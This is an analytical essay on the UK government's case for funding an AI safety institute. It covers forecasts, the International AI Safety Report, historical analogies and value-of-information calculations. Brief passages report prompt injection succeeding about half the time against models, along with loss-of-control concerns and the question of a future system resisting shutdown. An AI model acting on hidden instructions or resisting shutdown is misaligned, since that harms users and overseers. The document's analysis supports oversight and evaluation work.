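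By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The experts had predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, though not well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July, and superforecasters had given 2.3%. Across four tests of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. These results do not show that the experts were also right about extinction, because someone can underestimate AI progress and still be right that people will keep control of it. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with the best scores were neither more nor less worried about the long-term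 risks than the rest.

Experts and superforecasters were closer in more recent surveys on how much AI will matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, both groups gave AI about a one-in-three chance of being as important as electricity by 2040, and smaller chances of being even more important. Superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as experts had since the previous summer.

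Experts' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. This forecast is more useful to a finance ministry than one about extinction, because there is a fair chance of finding out whether it was right.

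### Whether developers gain from their own warnings

In October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. The worry is that a big company can afford the lawyers and testers that a licensing system requires, while a start-up or a group that gives its model away may not be able to. Warnings that a product might threaten civilisation can also work as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful.

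In the earlier example, if commercial benefits made a developer 60% likely, instead of 20%, to issue a warning even without a serious danger, the warning would multiply the odds by only 80/60. The minister's 1% belief would then rise to about 1.3%, not 4%.

Defenders of the companies reply that a company takes a risk when it warns people about its own product, because customers may leave and legislators may impose rules. How much it risks depends on what it asks for. The one-sentence statement committed its signers to nothing. The March letter would have set the leading laboratories back six months, and the three company heads who met Sunak did not sign it. Musk did, but he launched a rival AI company that July, and a pause for everyone ahead of him would hardly have hurt him. Altman's licensing proposal falls in between, since it would have restricted OpenAI but might have restricted its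 smaller competitors more. He told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, though as its chief executive he still had ordinary reasons to want it to do well.

A better reply to the charge of commercial self-interest is to rely on people outside the companies. Many signers were academics with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had left Google weeks earlier so that he could speak freely. Former laboratory staff may also have less to gain from a company's success than its current employees. Above all, thousands of researchers answered the AI Impacts survey anonymously, and they had nothing to gain commercially from writing 5% instead of zero. Academics do have their own interests, because alarm can bring them grants and attention. Some members of Congress also doubted the quality of AI safety research as a field. LeCun's employer, Meta, had an interest too, since it was giving its models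 away and licensing might have made that difficult.

The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to discount what the company heads said, and Sunak relied on them more than he needed to. It is a weaker objection to funding an institute, because a company hoping to shut out competitors would gain much more from a licensing agency than from a testing body with no licensing power.

### From worry to a budget

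Even well-founded worries about AI don't show how much governments should spend on safety. Grace and colleagues came closest to asking experts about this. About 70% of their respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had, although most did not think that work on making AI pursue its designers' real intentions was more valuable than other AI research. Respondents did not have to choose between safety research and other public spending, such as hospitals, and the question didn't mention government institutes.

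The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various extinction risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of about eight. After the tournament, when asked to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded relative to the risk it posed, not as the biggest danger. Underfunding is one of the better arguments for the early institutes, which were small and had few predecessors, but it gets weaker as budgets grow.

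A rough calculation shows why the two groups could agree on funding. A tenth of the UK's population is about 6.8 million people. At the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2100, the expected loss is about 145,000 British lives. At the experts' 12%, it is about 816,000. British transport officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so £100 million is worth spending if it saves 50 lives. To meet that standard, the taskforce would have to remove about one part in 2,900 of the risk on the superforecasters' figure, or one part in 16,000 on the experts', and both requirements look modest.

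Almost any project can pass a test like this if the imagined loss is big enough. The calculation also assumes that people's probability estimates are accurate, but the college graduates' estimates changed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be about seven lives, and £100 million would be too much to pay even to eliminate the risk.

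AI Impacts says that people should treat its figures as rough estimates, and that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Sunak proposed analysis of this kind in the same speech, from an international panel of experts who would write a report on the state of AI science.

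## The International AI Safety Report

Governments took up Sunak's proposal within days. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that at the Bletchley Park summit, 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver a report on them. The UK government also promised this "State of the Science" report in its founding paper for the UK institute. A review like this is better evidence than a signed statement because it has to cite research that others can check.

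### How the experts write it

Bengio leads an independent writing team that has full discretion over the content. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists checked early drafts, then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an international panel commented on the whole text. The EU, the UN, the OECD and about 30 governments had each nominated a panel member. The writers made the changes they thought appropriate. Panel members give technical feedback but don't approve the text, and the writers make no policy recommendations.

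Many nominees were academics, but some governments nominated officials. The first US member worked for the Department of Commerce, the parent department of the US institute. The UK nominated its chief scientific adviser in 2024 and the chief scientific adviser of DSIT, the department that funded the UK institute, in 2025. The secretariat, which organises the reviews, is based in the UK institute and gets help from Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. The UK government agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it.

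The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), summarised the work of 75 experts in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), by 96 experts, came out in January 2025 and went to a summit in Paris. A year between editions proved too long, so the team published an update on capabilities and risks in October 2025 and another on safeguards, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), in November. The second full edition, by Bengio and colleagues, followed in February 2026 with over 100 experts. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, even though it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

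### How the evidence changed

The three main editions cover less than two years, but the findings on some risks changed a lot.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems posed this risk | One system sometimes beat experts with internet access at planning how to produce a weapon | Several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices |
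| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | Systems found and exploited some software flaws on their own | In a competition, one AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were using AI |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lacked the necessary abilities | Same consensus, with modest progress towards those abilities | Systems still lacked the abilities but were improving |

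The evidence on cyberattacks improved most. In 2024 researchers were asking whether AI could carry out attacks at all, and by 2026 they could study real attackers who used it. The laboratory results came before much of the evidence from real attacks, which is some support for paying people to measure AI capabilities. In early 2026 AI still helped mainly with the preparatory stages of an attack, according to a summary by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. As in 2023, nobody knew whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

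On biological weapons, the experts found little evidence in 2024 that models were dangerous. In 2026 they addressed a slightly different question, reporting that companies had not found enough evidence that models were safe. A company may fail to rule out a danger because its model is more capable or because its tests are poor, and these explanations have different implications for policy. The January 2025 experiment is more informative because it compared a model with people who could use the internet. The UK government had complained in 2023 that no study did this. However, writing a good plan is much easier than making a weapon, and Bengio noted that real attempts would still take substantial expertise and resources.

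The findings on loss of control changed least. In January 2025, some experts thought loss of control was implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A year later they still disagreed widely. A government that funded an institute in 2023 mainly because of cyberattacks would have found more support for its decision in the later editions. One worried mainly about loss of control would have learned that models were acquiring some of the relevant abilities, but little about how likely loss of control was.

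### The evidence dilemma

Bengio set out the evidence dilemma in January 2025. AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, whereas researchers need time to collect evidence about its effects. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, a risk may arrive before they have prepared, and perhaps too late for them to respond. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that early measures can do harm, and that governments may get stuck with ones that don't work.

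The 2025 edition gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. This shows how quickly a problem can appear when many people get a new tool. It is a less useful guide to catastrophes, because teachers could see the cheating and change their assignments afterwards.

The International AI Safety Report covers evidence collected up to 5 December 2024. After that date, shortly before publication, OpenAI shared early results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio wrote in an added note that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. He cautioned that AI had improved since the team assessed the risks, and that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world. An international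 review can be out of date by the time it is published, which is a reason to employ people who can test new models as soon as they appear.

Bengio describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can decide in advance which test results would trigger which safeguards, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it. Both depend on good tests, which need funding.

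Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, that it would cost £100 billion if it were, and that £10 billion of safeguards would prevent it. Buying the safeguards now isn't worthwhile, because they would save only £5 billion on average. A perfect test would let the government buy them only if the danger was real. It would then spend £0.5 billion on average instead of losing £5 billion, so it would be worth paying up to £4.5 billion for the test.

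Real tests miss things and raise false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Let *q* be the chance that, if the danger is real, testers find it in time and the government acts. Let *f* be the chance that the government buys the safeguards because of a false alarm. The value of testing, before paying for the tests, is:

*p* × *q* × (*L* − *C*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

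With no false alarms, £100 million of testing breaks even in this example if *q* is a little over 2%. If *f* is 5%, *q* has to be about 13% for the testing to break even. If *f* is 5% and *q* is only 10%, the government would do slightly better to ignore the testers, even if they worked for free.

These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why someone can use the same evidence to support funding an institute and oppose expensive rules. Testing costs much less than most safeguards, and a government can stop paying for it. But *q* will be low if companies ignore the warnings. An institute can also continue after it stops being useful, so the worry about getting stuck with ineffective measures applies to institutes as well as laws.

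The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came close to recommending, in its conclusion, that governments spend money. It invoked the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments shouldn't wait for full proof before guarding against serious harm, and said this implied an urgent need "to put resources into understanding and addressing these risks". It didn't say how much to spend or through what kind of body, and the principle doesn't settle either question.

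A UN scientific panel described the same dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so this is weak evidence that scientists reached the idea independently.

### Comparison with the climate panel

The obvious model for the International AI Safety Report is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, drew on the experience of climate change when it called a shared, science-based picture of reality an important first step towards collective action. The AI report differs from the IPCC's reports in ways that affect how much a finance ministry can rely on each.

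Government delegations approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and lets governments weaken the wording, but it also makes the result hard for them to disown. Bengio's panel does not vote on the International AI Safety Report in this way. When the US, which had commented on earlier drafts, declined to back the 2026 edition, the others published without it, and 29 countries remained on the panel. The lack of line-by-line approval gave the writers speed and independence, but it also meant that governments never had to accept the findings.

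The IPCC also uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. It separately rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The International AI Safety Report mostly uses phrases such as "broad consensus" and "some experts", which a treasury can't put into a calculation. British intelligence analysts had attached percentages to their forecasts in 2023, so the officials' annex was more precise about probability than the scientific review that followed it. The 2026 edition added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, but these mainly concern how capable AI will become.

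Climate scientists also have far more evidence, including over a century of temperature measurements. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science cited over 14,000 works, about ten times as many as the 2026 AI report. No comparable record exists for AI, so putting a number on the chance of losing control of it could make a guess look like a measurement. The IPCC itself had no common guidance on describing uncertainty until its third assessment, in 2001. It's reasonable to expect less precision from a younger field, but it would be a mistake to treat the AI report as having the IPCC's authority just because it has a similar list of countries.

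### Sources and independence

The International AI Safety Report cites some work that hasn't been peer reviewed, meaning checked by other specialists for a journal or conference. Its writers look for sources that are original, engage with the literature, answer objections, explain their methods, acknowledge their limitations and have influenced other scientists. A company's paper about its own model can meet all of these criteria. Of 86 consecutive entries in the interim edition's reference list, mostly on what models can do, 35 link to preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review, and another eight are company web pages.

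It is fair for the report to use companies' own evidence, because a journal article about a model may appear after the model is obsolete, and companies can run tests that outsiders can't. But this leaves the report weakest where a government most needs independent evidence. The 2026 finding on biological weapons relies on companies' tests of their own models, and some of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from their security teams. Those companies had the same commercial interests as in 2023, but Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took on the cost of extra safeguards in 2025, which is more persuasive than signing a statement.

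The UK institute also has a conflict of interest, because it hosts the secretariat of a report on the dangers that justify its budget. The interim edition reported broad agreement among experts that understanding general-purpose AI should be a priority, which is the institute's own work. Besides arranging meetings, the secretariat worked with Bengio to bring the panel to a consensus. In 2026 it had nine named staff at the UK institute and five at Mila. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, restated the government's commitment to institutions "including the AI Security Institute".

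The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content, and Bengio says the writers' independence was an important condition for him. The choice of contributors is more reassuring than either statement. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are well known for their scepticism about AI catastrophe, although taking part doesn't mean they endorse every finding. The interim edition also contained conclusions inconvenient for anyone seeking funding, such as the lack of strong evidence on biological weapons. Bengio kept company representatives out of that edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to comment on later ones.

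Panel members could also have their objections printed. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, thought the interim edition's tone was excessively negative and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. One would expect that kind of bias if the host had influenced the text, but only one member had objections recorded. The IPCC has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since individual governments pay for the offices that support its authors. Moving the secretariat out of the UK institute would be a simple improvement. The UK had accepted the idea in principle by early 2025, but the secretariat was still there a year later.

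### What it could justify

The report came too late to justify the first funding decisions, because the interim edition appeared 13 months after the UK announced its taskforce and six months after the institute opened. Ministers could use the findings only when deciding whether to continue the funding, and at what level.

For those later decisions, the report provides much stronger evidence that some dangers were growing than that a public testing body reduces them. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that important gaps remained in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. According to developers' own figures, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time when allowed ten attempts.

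## Historical analogies in the case for the institutes

People making the British case in 2023 had no AI catastrophe to cite, so they often used historical analogies. The main ones compared AI, or the new body that would test it, with a Soviet satellite, a vaccine programme, a wartime codebreaking centre and the law on fertility treatment. Another was Sunak's comparison with the climate panel.

| Comparison | Who made it, and when | Purpose |
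|---|---|---|
| Covid Vaccine Taskforce | UK government, April 2023 | To show that a small expert body can deliver quickly |
| Law on embryos after IVF | Jean Innes, incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, September 2023 | To show that there was less time than in the 1980s |
| WannaCry cyberattack | Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI taskforce, September 2023 | To show that security risks affect daily life |
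| Pandemics and nuclear war | Rishi Sunak, October 2023 | To show that extinction risk deserves priority |
| Sputnik | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary, November 2023 | To show that AI had taken people by surprise |
| I. J. Good on science fiction | Donelan, November 2023 | To get a hearing for disputed risks |
| Cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety | UK institute's founding paper, November 2023 | To show that reporting systems can work |
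| Bletchley Park | Sunak, November 2023 | To present Britain as a natural host |
| Covid | Greg Clark, chair of a Commons committee, December 2023 | To press for preparation against an unknown threat |

Some of the historical analogies were ordinary speechwriting, and it would be unfair to judge them as evidence. But speakers also used analogies where a spending case would normally have data, to argue that the danger was real, that time was short or that a certain type of body could succeed. An analogy supports such a claim only if AI shares whatever produced the outcome in the earlier case.

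### Whether the danger was real

Sunak took the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war from the experts' May 2023 statement. The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), turned the comparison into a claim about the size of the risk, as the statement's publisher had done.

Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war conveys how bad some experts thought AI could get, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether they were right. At least five pandemics began between 1918 and 2020, so officials can make a rough estimate of how often they occur. Nuclear war has no known rate, but atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, so their effects are known. In 2023, loss of control over AI had no known rate either, and nobody had shown that it could happen outside a laboratory.

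In the same speech, Sunak likened AI to the industrial revolution, electricity and the internet, and said that each had brought new dangers. Societies dealt with many of those dangers by learning from accidents, so the same examples could also be used to argue for waiting for incidents before spending money.

Hogarth made a more concrete comparison. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he told the House of Lords that the WannaCry ransomware attack had cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. He said that cryptocurrencies had made this kind of attack possible, and he expected AI to create new openings for attackers too. WannaCry is a real example of a new technology enabling an expensive crime, but the National Audit Office found that the NHS could have prevented it with basic security measures, so a body that tests AI models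 would have been an indirect remedy. By Hogarth's figure, preventing one such attack would have saved slightly less than the taskforce's first £100 million.

Donelan quoted Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, in her foreword to the UK government's founding paper for the institute: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The line comes from a 1965 paper in which Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, until they left people far behind. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, which is a reason for caution about similar forecasts but doesn't refute his argument. The quotation is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a risk because it sounds like science fiction,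 but it can't show which of those risks justify public money.

By late 2026 ministers needed such quotations less. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of AI that improves itself without human direction, which is close to what Good described. Burnham relied on briefings from the institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies. He also cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said appeared to have involved AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work.

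### Whether there was time to wait

Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" because it had surprised people. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA within a year. Sputnik is therefore a good precedent for founding a public body after a technological shock.

It is also a precedent for overestimating a threat. American politicians soon claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and used this "missile gap" to argue for more weapons. In 1961 US intelligence analysts, who by then had satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The whole episode is a reason to measure AI before spending heavily on defences against it, which is a better argument for a testing institute than the one Donelan made.

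Innes, from Britain's national institute for AI research, made the comparison with fertility treatment. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, and Parliament did not pass a law on embryos until 1990. In between, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock worked out what the rules should be. Innes told the Lords that nobody would have 12 years to do this for AI.

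The history of IVF can't show how fast AI will develop. Britain could take 12 years to legislate on IVF partly because few clinics offered it and mistakes were unlikely to spread beyond them. The claim that AI is different needs separate evidence. Donelan offered some on 13 December 2023, when she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that a law takes about a year to pass and that the next models would arrive within six months. She concluded that the government should build up its ability to test models before legislating.

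Hogarth drew a different lesson from IVF, which he thought Britain had handled well because universities and the public sector understood the technology. He contrasted this with AI, where private companies were now doing most of the leading work, and used the contrast to justify hiring AI researchers into government. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, pointed out that Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist, and that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist. He replied that he was only 11 weeks into the job and would add more members.

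Harding had the stronger argument, because Warnock's committee mainly had to decide what society should allow, which laboratory tests can't settle. A closer precedent for the institute is the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which two medical bodies set up in 1985 to oversee IVF clinics until Parliament passed a law. Like the institute, it had no legal powers, and it oversaw the clinics for several years.

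Clark used Covid to press the government at the December hearing. If the pandemic had taught ministers to prepare systematically for unexpected threats, he asked, why not publish an analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers over AI? Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, answered that the work was continuous and that the department might at some point be able to share more of it.

Covid is an awkward example to use in arguing for preparedness, because Britain had prepared for a pandemic. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong one, having planned mainly for influenza. This is a stronger reason to fund people who can respond to whatever threat appears than to write detailed plans for one scenario.

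### What the Vaccine Taskforce could show

Ministers relied most on the analogy with the Covid Vaccine Taskforce. In April 2023, the UK government said it had modelled the AI taskforce on that body. That June, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government said it wanted to copy the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority".

When the Vaccine Taskforce asked for money, nobody had to argue about whether the danger existed. Covid had killed tens of thousands of people in the UK by July 2020, when the Treasury agreed to a £5.2 billion business case. The doubt was about the remedy. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, specialists gave any single vaccine only a 5–10% chance of proving safe and effective, so the taskforce secured access to seven. If the seven had independent chances, the probability that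 at least one would work was:

1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 30% on the pessimistic estimate

1 − 0.90^7 ≈ 52% on the optimistic one

The chances weren't fully independent, because most of the vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus, and a problem with that target could have made several fail together. The taskforce reduced this risk somewhat by choosing vaccines that used different technologies.

Even a 30% chance of success was enough to justify spending £5.2 billion. British transport officials value preventing a death at £2 million, so the spending would be worthwhile if it were certain to save 2,600 lives, or had a 30% chance of saving about 8,600. By September 2022, British regulators had approved six of the seven vaccines, and the review estimates that vaccination had saved 123,100 lives in England. The taskforce can't take credit for all of them, since Britain would eventually have got vaccines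 without it.

This is a real precedent for funding something that may well fail. But the Treasury could estimate whether the earlier spending was worthwhile because it knew the disease was killing people and had a rough estimate of the chance that the money would help. It had no figure for the harm AI would cause or for the chance that the AI taskforce would reduce it, and the earlier body's success couldn't provide either.

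The Vaccine Taskforce is more useful as a guide to running such a body. Both it and the Frontier AI Taskforce had a chair from the investment world who reported to the prime minister, and both brought in specialists from outside government. The vaccine specialists had to judge about 200 candidate vaccines, many from private companies, which is somewhat like judging companies' AI models. Recruitment to the AI taskforce also went well. In its first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that he had found one frontier AI researcher in the department, with three years' experience, and that 11 weeks later the team had over 50 years' experience between them.

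The "delegated authority" was more limited than the phrase suggests. A panel of four ministers took all the key spending decisions on vaccines, and the AI taskforce's report acknowledges that it followed the same Treasury controls as the rest of its department. The Vaccine Taskforce also had billions of pounds to spend on companies' products, which gave vaccine makers that wanted orders a reason to cooperate. The AI taskforce lacked this advantage and mostly had to ask companies for access.

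The Vaccine Taskforce's success was also easier to judge than the AI taskforce's. In December 2020, six months after the Vaccine Taskforce started work, the UK government publication *Government's Vaccines Taskforce has worked decisively and at great pace* reported access to 357 million doses. Hogarth's figure of 50 years of experience measured the AI taskforce's inputs rather than its results. The Vaccine Taskforce also had a job it could finish, and it closed in September 2022, whereas ministers set up the UK institute for the long term.

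Ministers first applied this model to the AI taskforce when its main purpose was to help Britain adopt AI, and they kept it when the purpose changed, so they did not choose it because of anything specific to AI risk. *Mission Possible* (2023), a report on lessons from the pandemic, notes that the government had also adopted the model for cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction, after dismantling the original. In July 2026, in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers used it again for a new taskforce on growth and public services. Its chair, Lord Vallance, had helped to lead the vaccine effort.

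### Other models for a public body

Bletchley Park was a minor part of the argument for the institutes. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, recalled that Turing and others had broken the Enigma cipher there, and said there could be no more fitting place to meet. The codebreakers show that a government can gather brilliant people for secret technical work, but they knew when they had succeeded because they could read the enemy's messages.

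The founding paper's comparison with cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety is modest and fairly sound. The UK government wanted ways for the public to report harms from AI and for companies to disclose information about their systems, and it noted that these sectors already had similar processes. Those processes show that such reporting is feasible. But British law requires food businesses and nuclear operators to report serious problems, while the institute planned to rely on voluntary reports. Its plans were closer to the practice in cybersecurity of researchers voluntarily telling a company about a flaw.

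People also proposed international models. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea the next month. The idea was still current in 2026, when Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* reported a similar proposal from a candidate to succeed him.

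Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, so they were not acting before the danger had been demonstrated. Its inspectors also track uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to produce, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is another popular analogy. It shows that countries can share the cost of expensive research for decades, but its founders were not trying to prevent a disaster.

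### What critics compared AI with

After Sunak's October speech, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts complained he was still focusing on speculative catastrophes at the expense of harm that AI was already causing. People with this concern tended to use different historical analogies.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, compared software engineers to the scribes who gained power after the invention of writing because few other people could write. He worried about who would control AI. Ben Brooks of Stability AI feared that AI would become as concentrated as the internet, which had ended up with one dominant search engine and a few big social media and cloud companies. Stability AI released its models openly and stood to gain from policies that favoured openness, but the history Brooks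 described is real. On either view, a government might do more good by protecting competition than by testing for catastrophic risks.

Lawrence also recalled that when Wikipedia appeared, people predicted the end of encyclopaedias and of truth, yet most of us now rely on it. GPT-2, an early language model, is a closer example of a scare that came to little. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

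Both cases are less reassuring than they first appear. Lawrence explained that Wikipedia had stayed reliable because dedicated editors followed agreed procedures, so it took work to keep the fears about it from coming true. The alarm about GPT-2 was premature, but criminals did use later models for scams. A false alarm about one model may be a reasonable warning about its successors, although it also gives people grounds to discount the next warning.

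Sceptics can accurately list scares that faded, and ministers can do the same for disasters that people should have seen coming, but neither list shows how often such warnings come true. Finding that out would require collecting warnings without knowing how they turned out, then counting how many came true. Even that count would be hard to interpret where people had acted on the warning, as with the year-2000 computer bug.

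Officials could make the case without historical analogies. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November, an MP asked Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, why the institute was necessary. Mian repeated Sunak's argument about companies marking their own homework, and added that the science of evaluation was at the early stage where public money is most useful. Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave the example of OpenAI, which had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no serious rival. He expected much greater pressure to release GPT-4's successor early, a prediction about companies' behaviour that people could check against the next release.

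## Measuring AI as a reason for funding in itself

At the same hearing, Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk of someone misusing the models of 2023 for, say, a large cyberattack or a biological attack was "relatively low". He was more concerned about the next generation. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected developers to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models of 2024. More investment tended to make models more capable, but he said neither governments nor developers could tell in advance what a particular model could do.

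Ministers can justify paying to measure AI without showing that it is dangerous. They have to show only that they can't judge the danger without their own testers, and that finding out is worth the cost, which isn't true of everything they don't know. This was probably the government's best argument, because it was much easier for ministers to show that they didn't know how dangerous AI was than to show that it was dangerous.

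### The reasoning in the founding paper

In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government argued that it could make effective AI policy only if it understood the technology better. It therefore gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise", which makes sense whether AI turns out to be dangerous or harmless. It is hard to tell whether the institute has succeeded. Its staff could record what they expect each new model to do and later count their mistakes, but the founding paper doesn't require this. Three years after that paper, the Prime Minister's Office wrote that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Ministers may still have learned of this progress sooner than they would have without an institute.

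Michelle Donelan promised in the foreword that the institute would move the debate from "the speculative and philosophical" towards the empirical. This is realistic for some questions. Testers can find out whether a model gives working instructions for growing a virus, but not whether anyone will ask for them or whether a future system would resist being switched off. Officials accepted that evaluations might have fundamental limits, and they planned research into why testers underestimate what models can do.

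The UK government also pointed out that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them. The companies had no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. That is a good reason for independent testing, but a university or non-profit organisation could do it instead of the state if companies gave it access to their models.

National security is a better reason for a public body. To judge whether a model's advice on making a weapon is correct, a tester has to know the answer, and governments try to limit how many people do. The UK government concluded that only governments could run such tests. Clifford agreed that companies didn't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats. Private money can't easily replace the state for these tests, but they are only part of the institute's work. Officials also wanted it to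 study bias, privacy and the effects of AI on democracy, and they named several British organisations that were already working on these subjects.

In December 2023, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that no country had "a full handle on exactly what the risks are". She gave this as a reason for testing models before legislating.

### An earlier proposal for government monitoring

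In August 2021, before the institute existed and more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. They compared the data they wanted with inflation figures and traffic counts, which governments collect routinely without having to show that a crisis is coming. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts from time to time, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard.

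Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly to detect changes. One of their examples is Gender Shades, a 2018 academic project which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its system, which shows that a measurement can change a company's behaviour even when the researchers have no legal power over it. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups.

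Some evidence suggests that the proposal, or at least the thinking behind it, reached the people who planned the institute. Whittlestone and Clark thank Clifford, among others, for discussions and feedback. They also warned that without government involvement, industry could end up able to "mark their own work", which is very close to the phrase Sunak used two years later. This doesn't prove that ministers got the idea from them.

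In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test products any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' secrets. The British institute instead relies on seeing models before release. This lets its testers give earlier warnings, but a company can refuse them access.

Whittlestone and Clark also warned that their proposal might fail if a government set up a measurement body that was poorly connected to the rest of government and didn't produce the information policymakers needed. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each designed for a particular policy need.

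### What a test is worth

Economists would price this kind of argument by calculating the value of information. They first work out the expected loss if the government makes the best choice it can now. Then they work out the expected loss if it can see a test result before choosing, averaged over the possible results. The difference is the most that the government should pay for the test:

value of the test = expected loss from the best choice now − expected loss when the choice can follow the result

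Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a new model would enable criminals to do £10 billion of damage, and that £1 billion of emergency security work would prevent all of it. Doing nothing would cost £2 billion on average, so a government without a test should pay the £1 billion. With a perfect test, it would pay only if the model was dangerous, which would cost £0.2 billion on average. The test would therefore be worth up to £0.8 billion.

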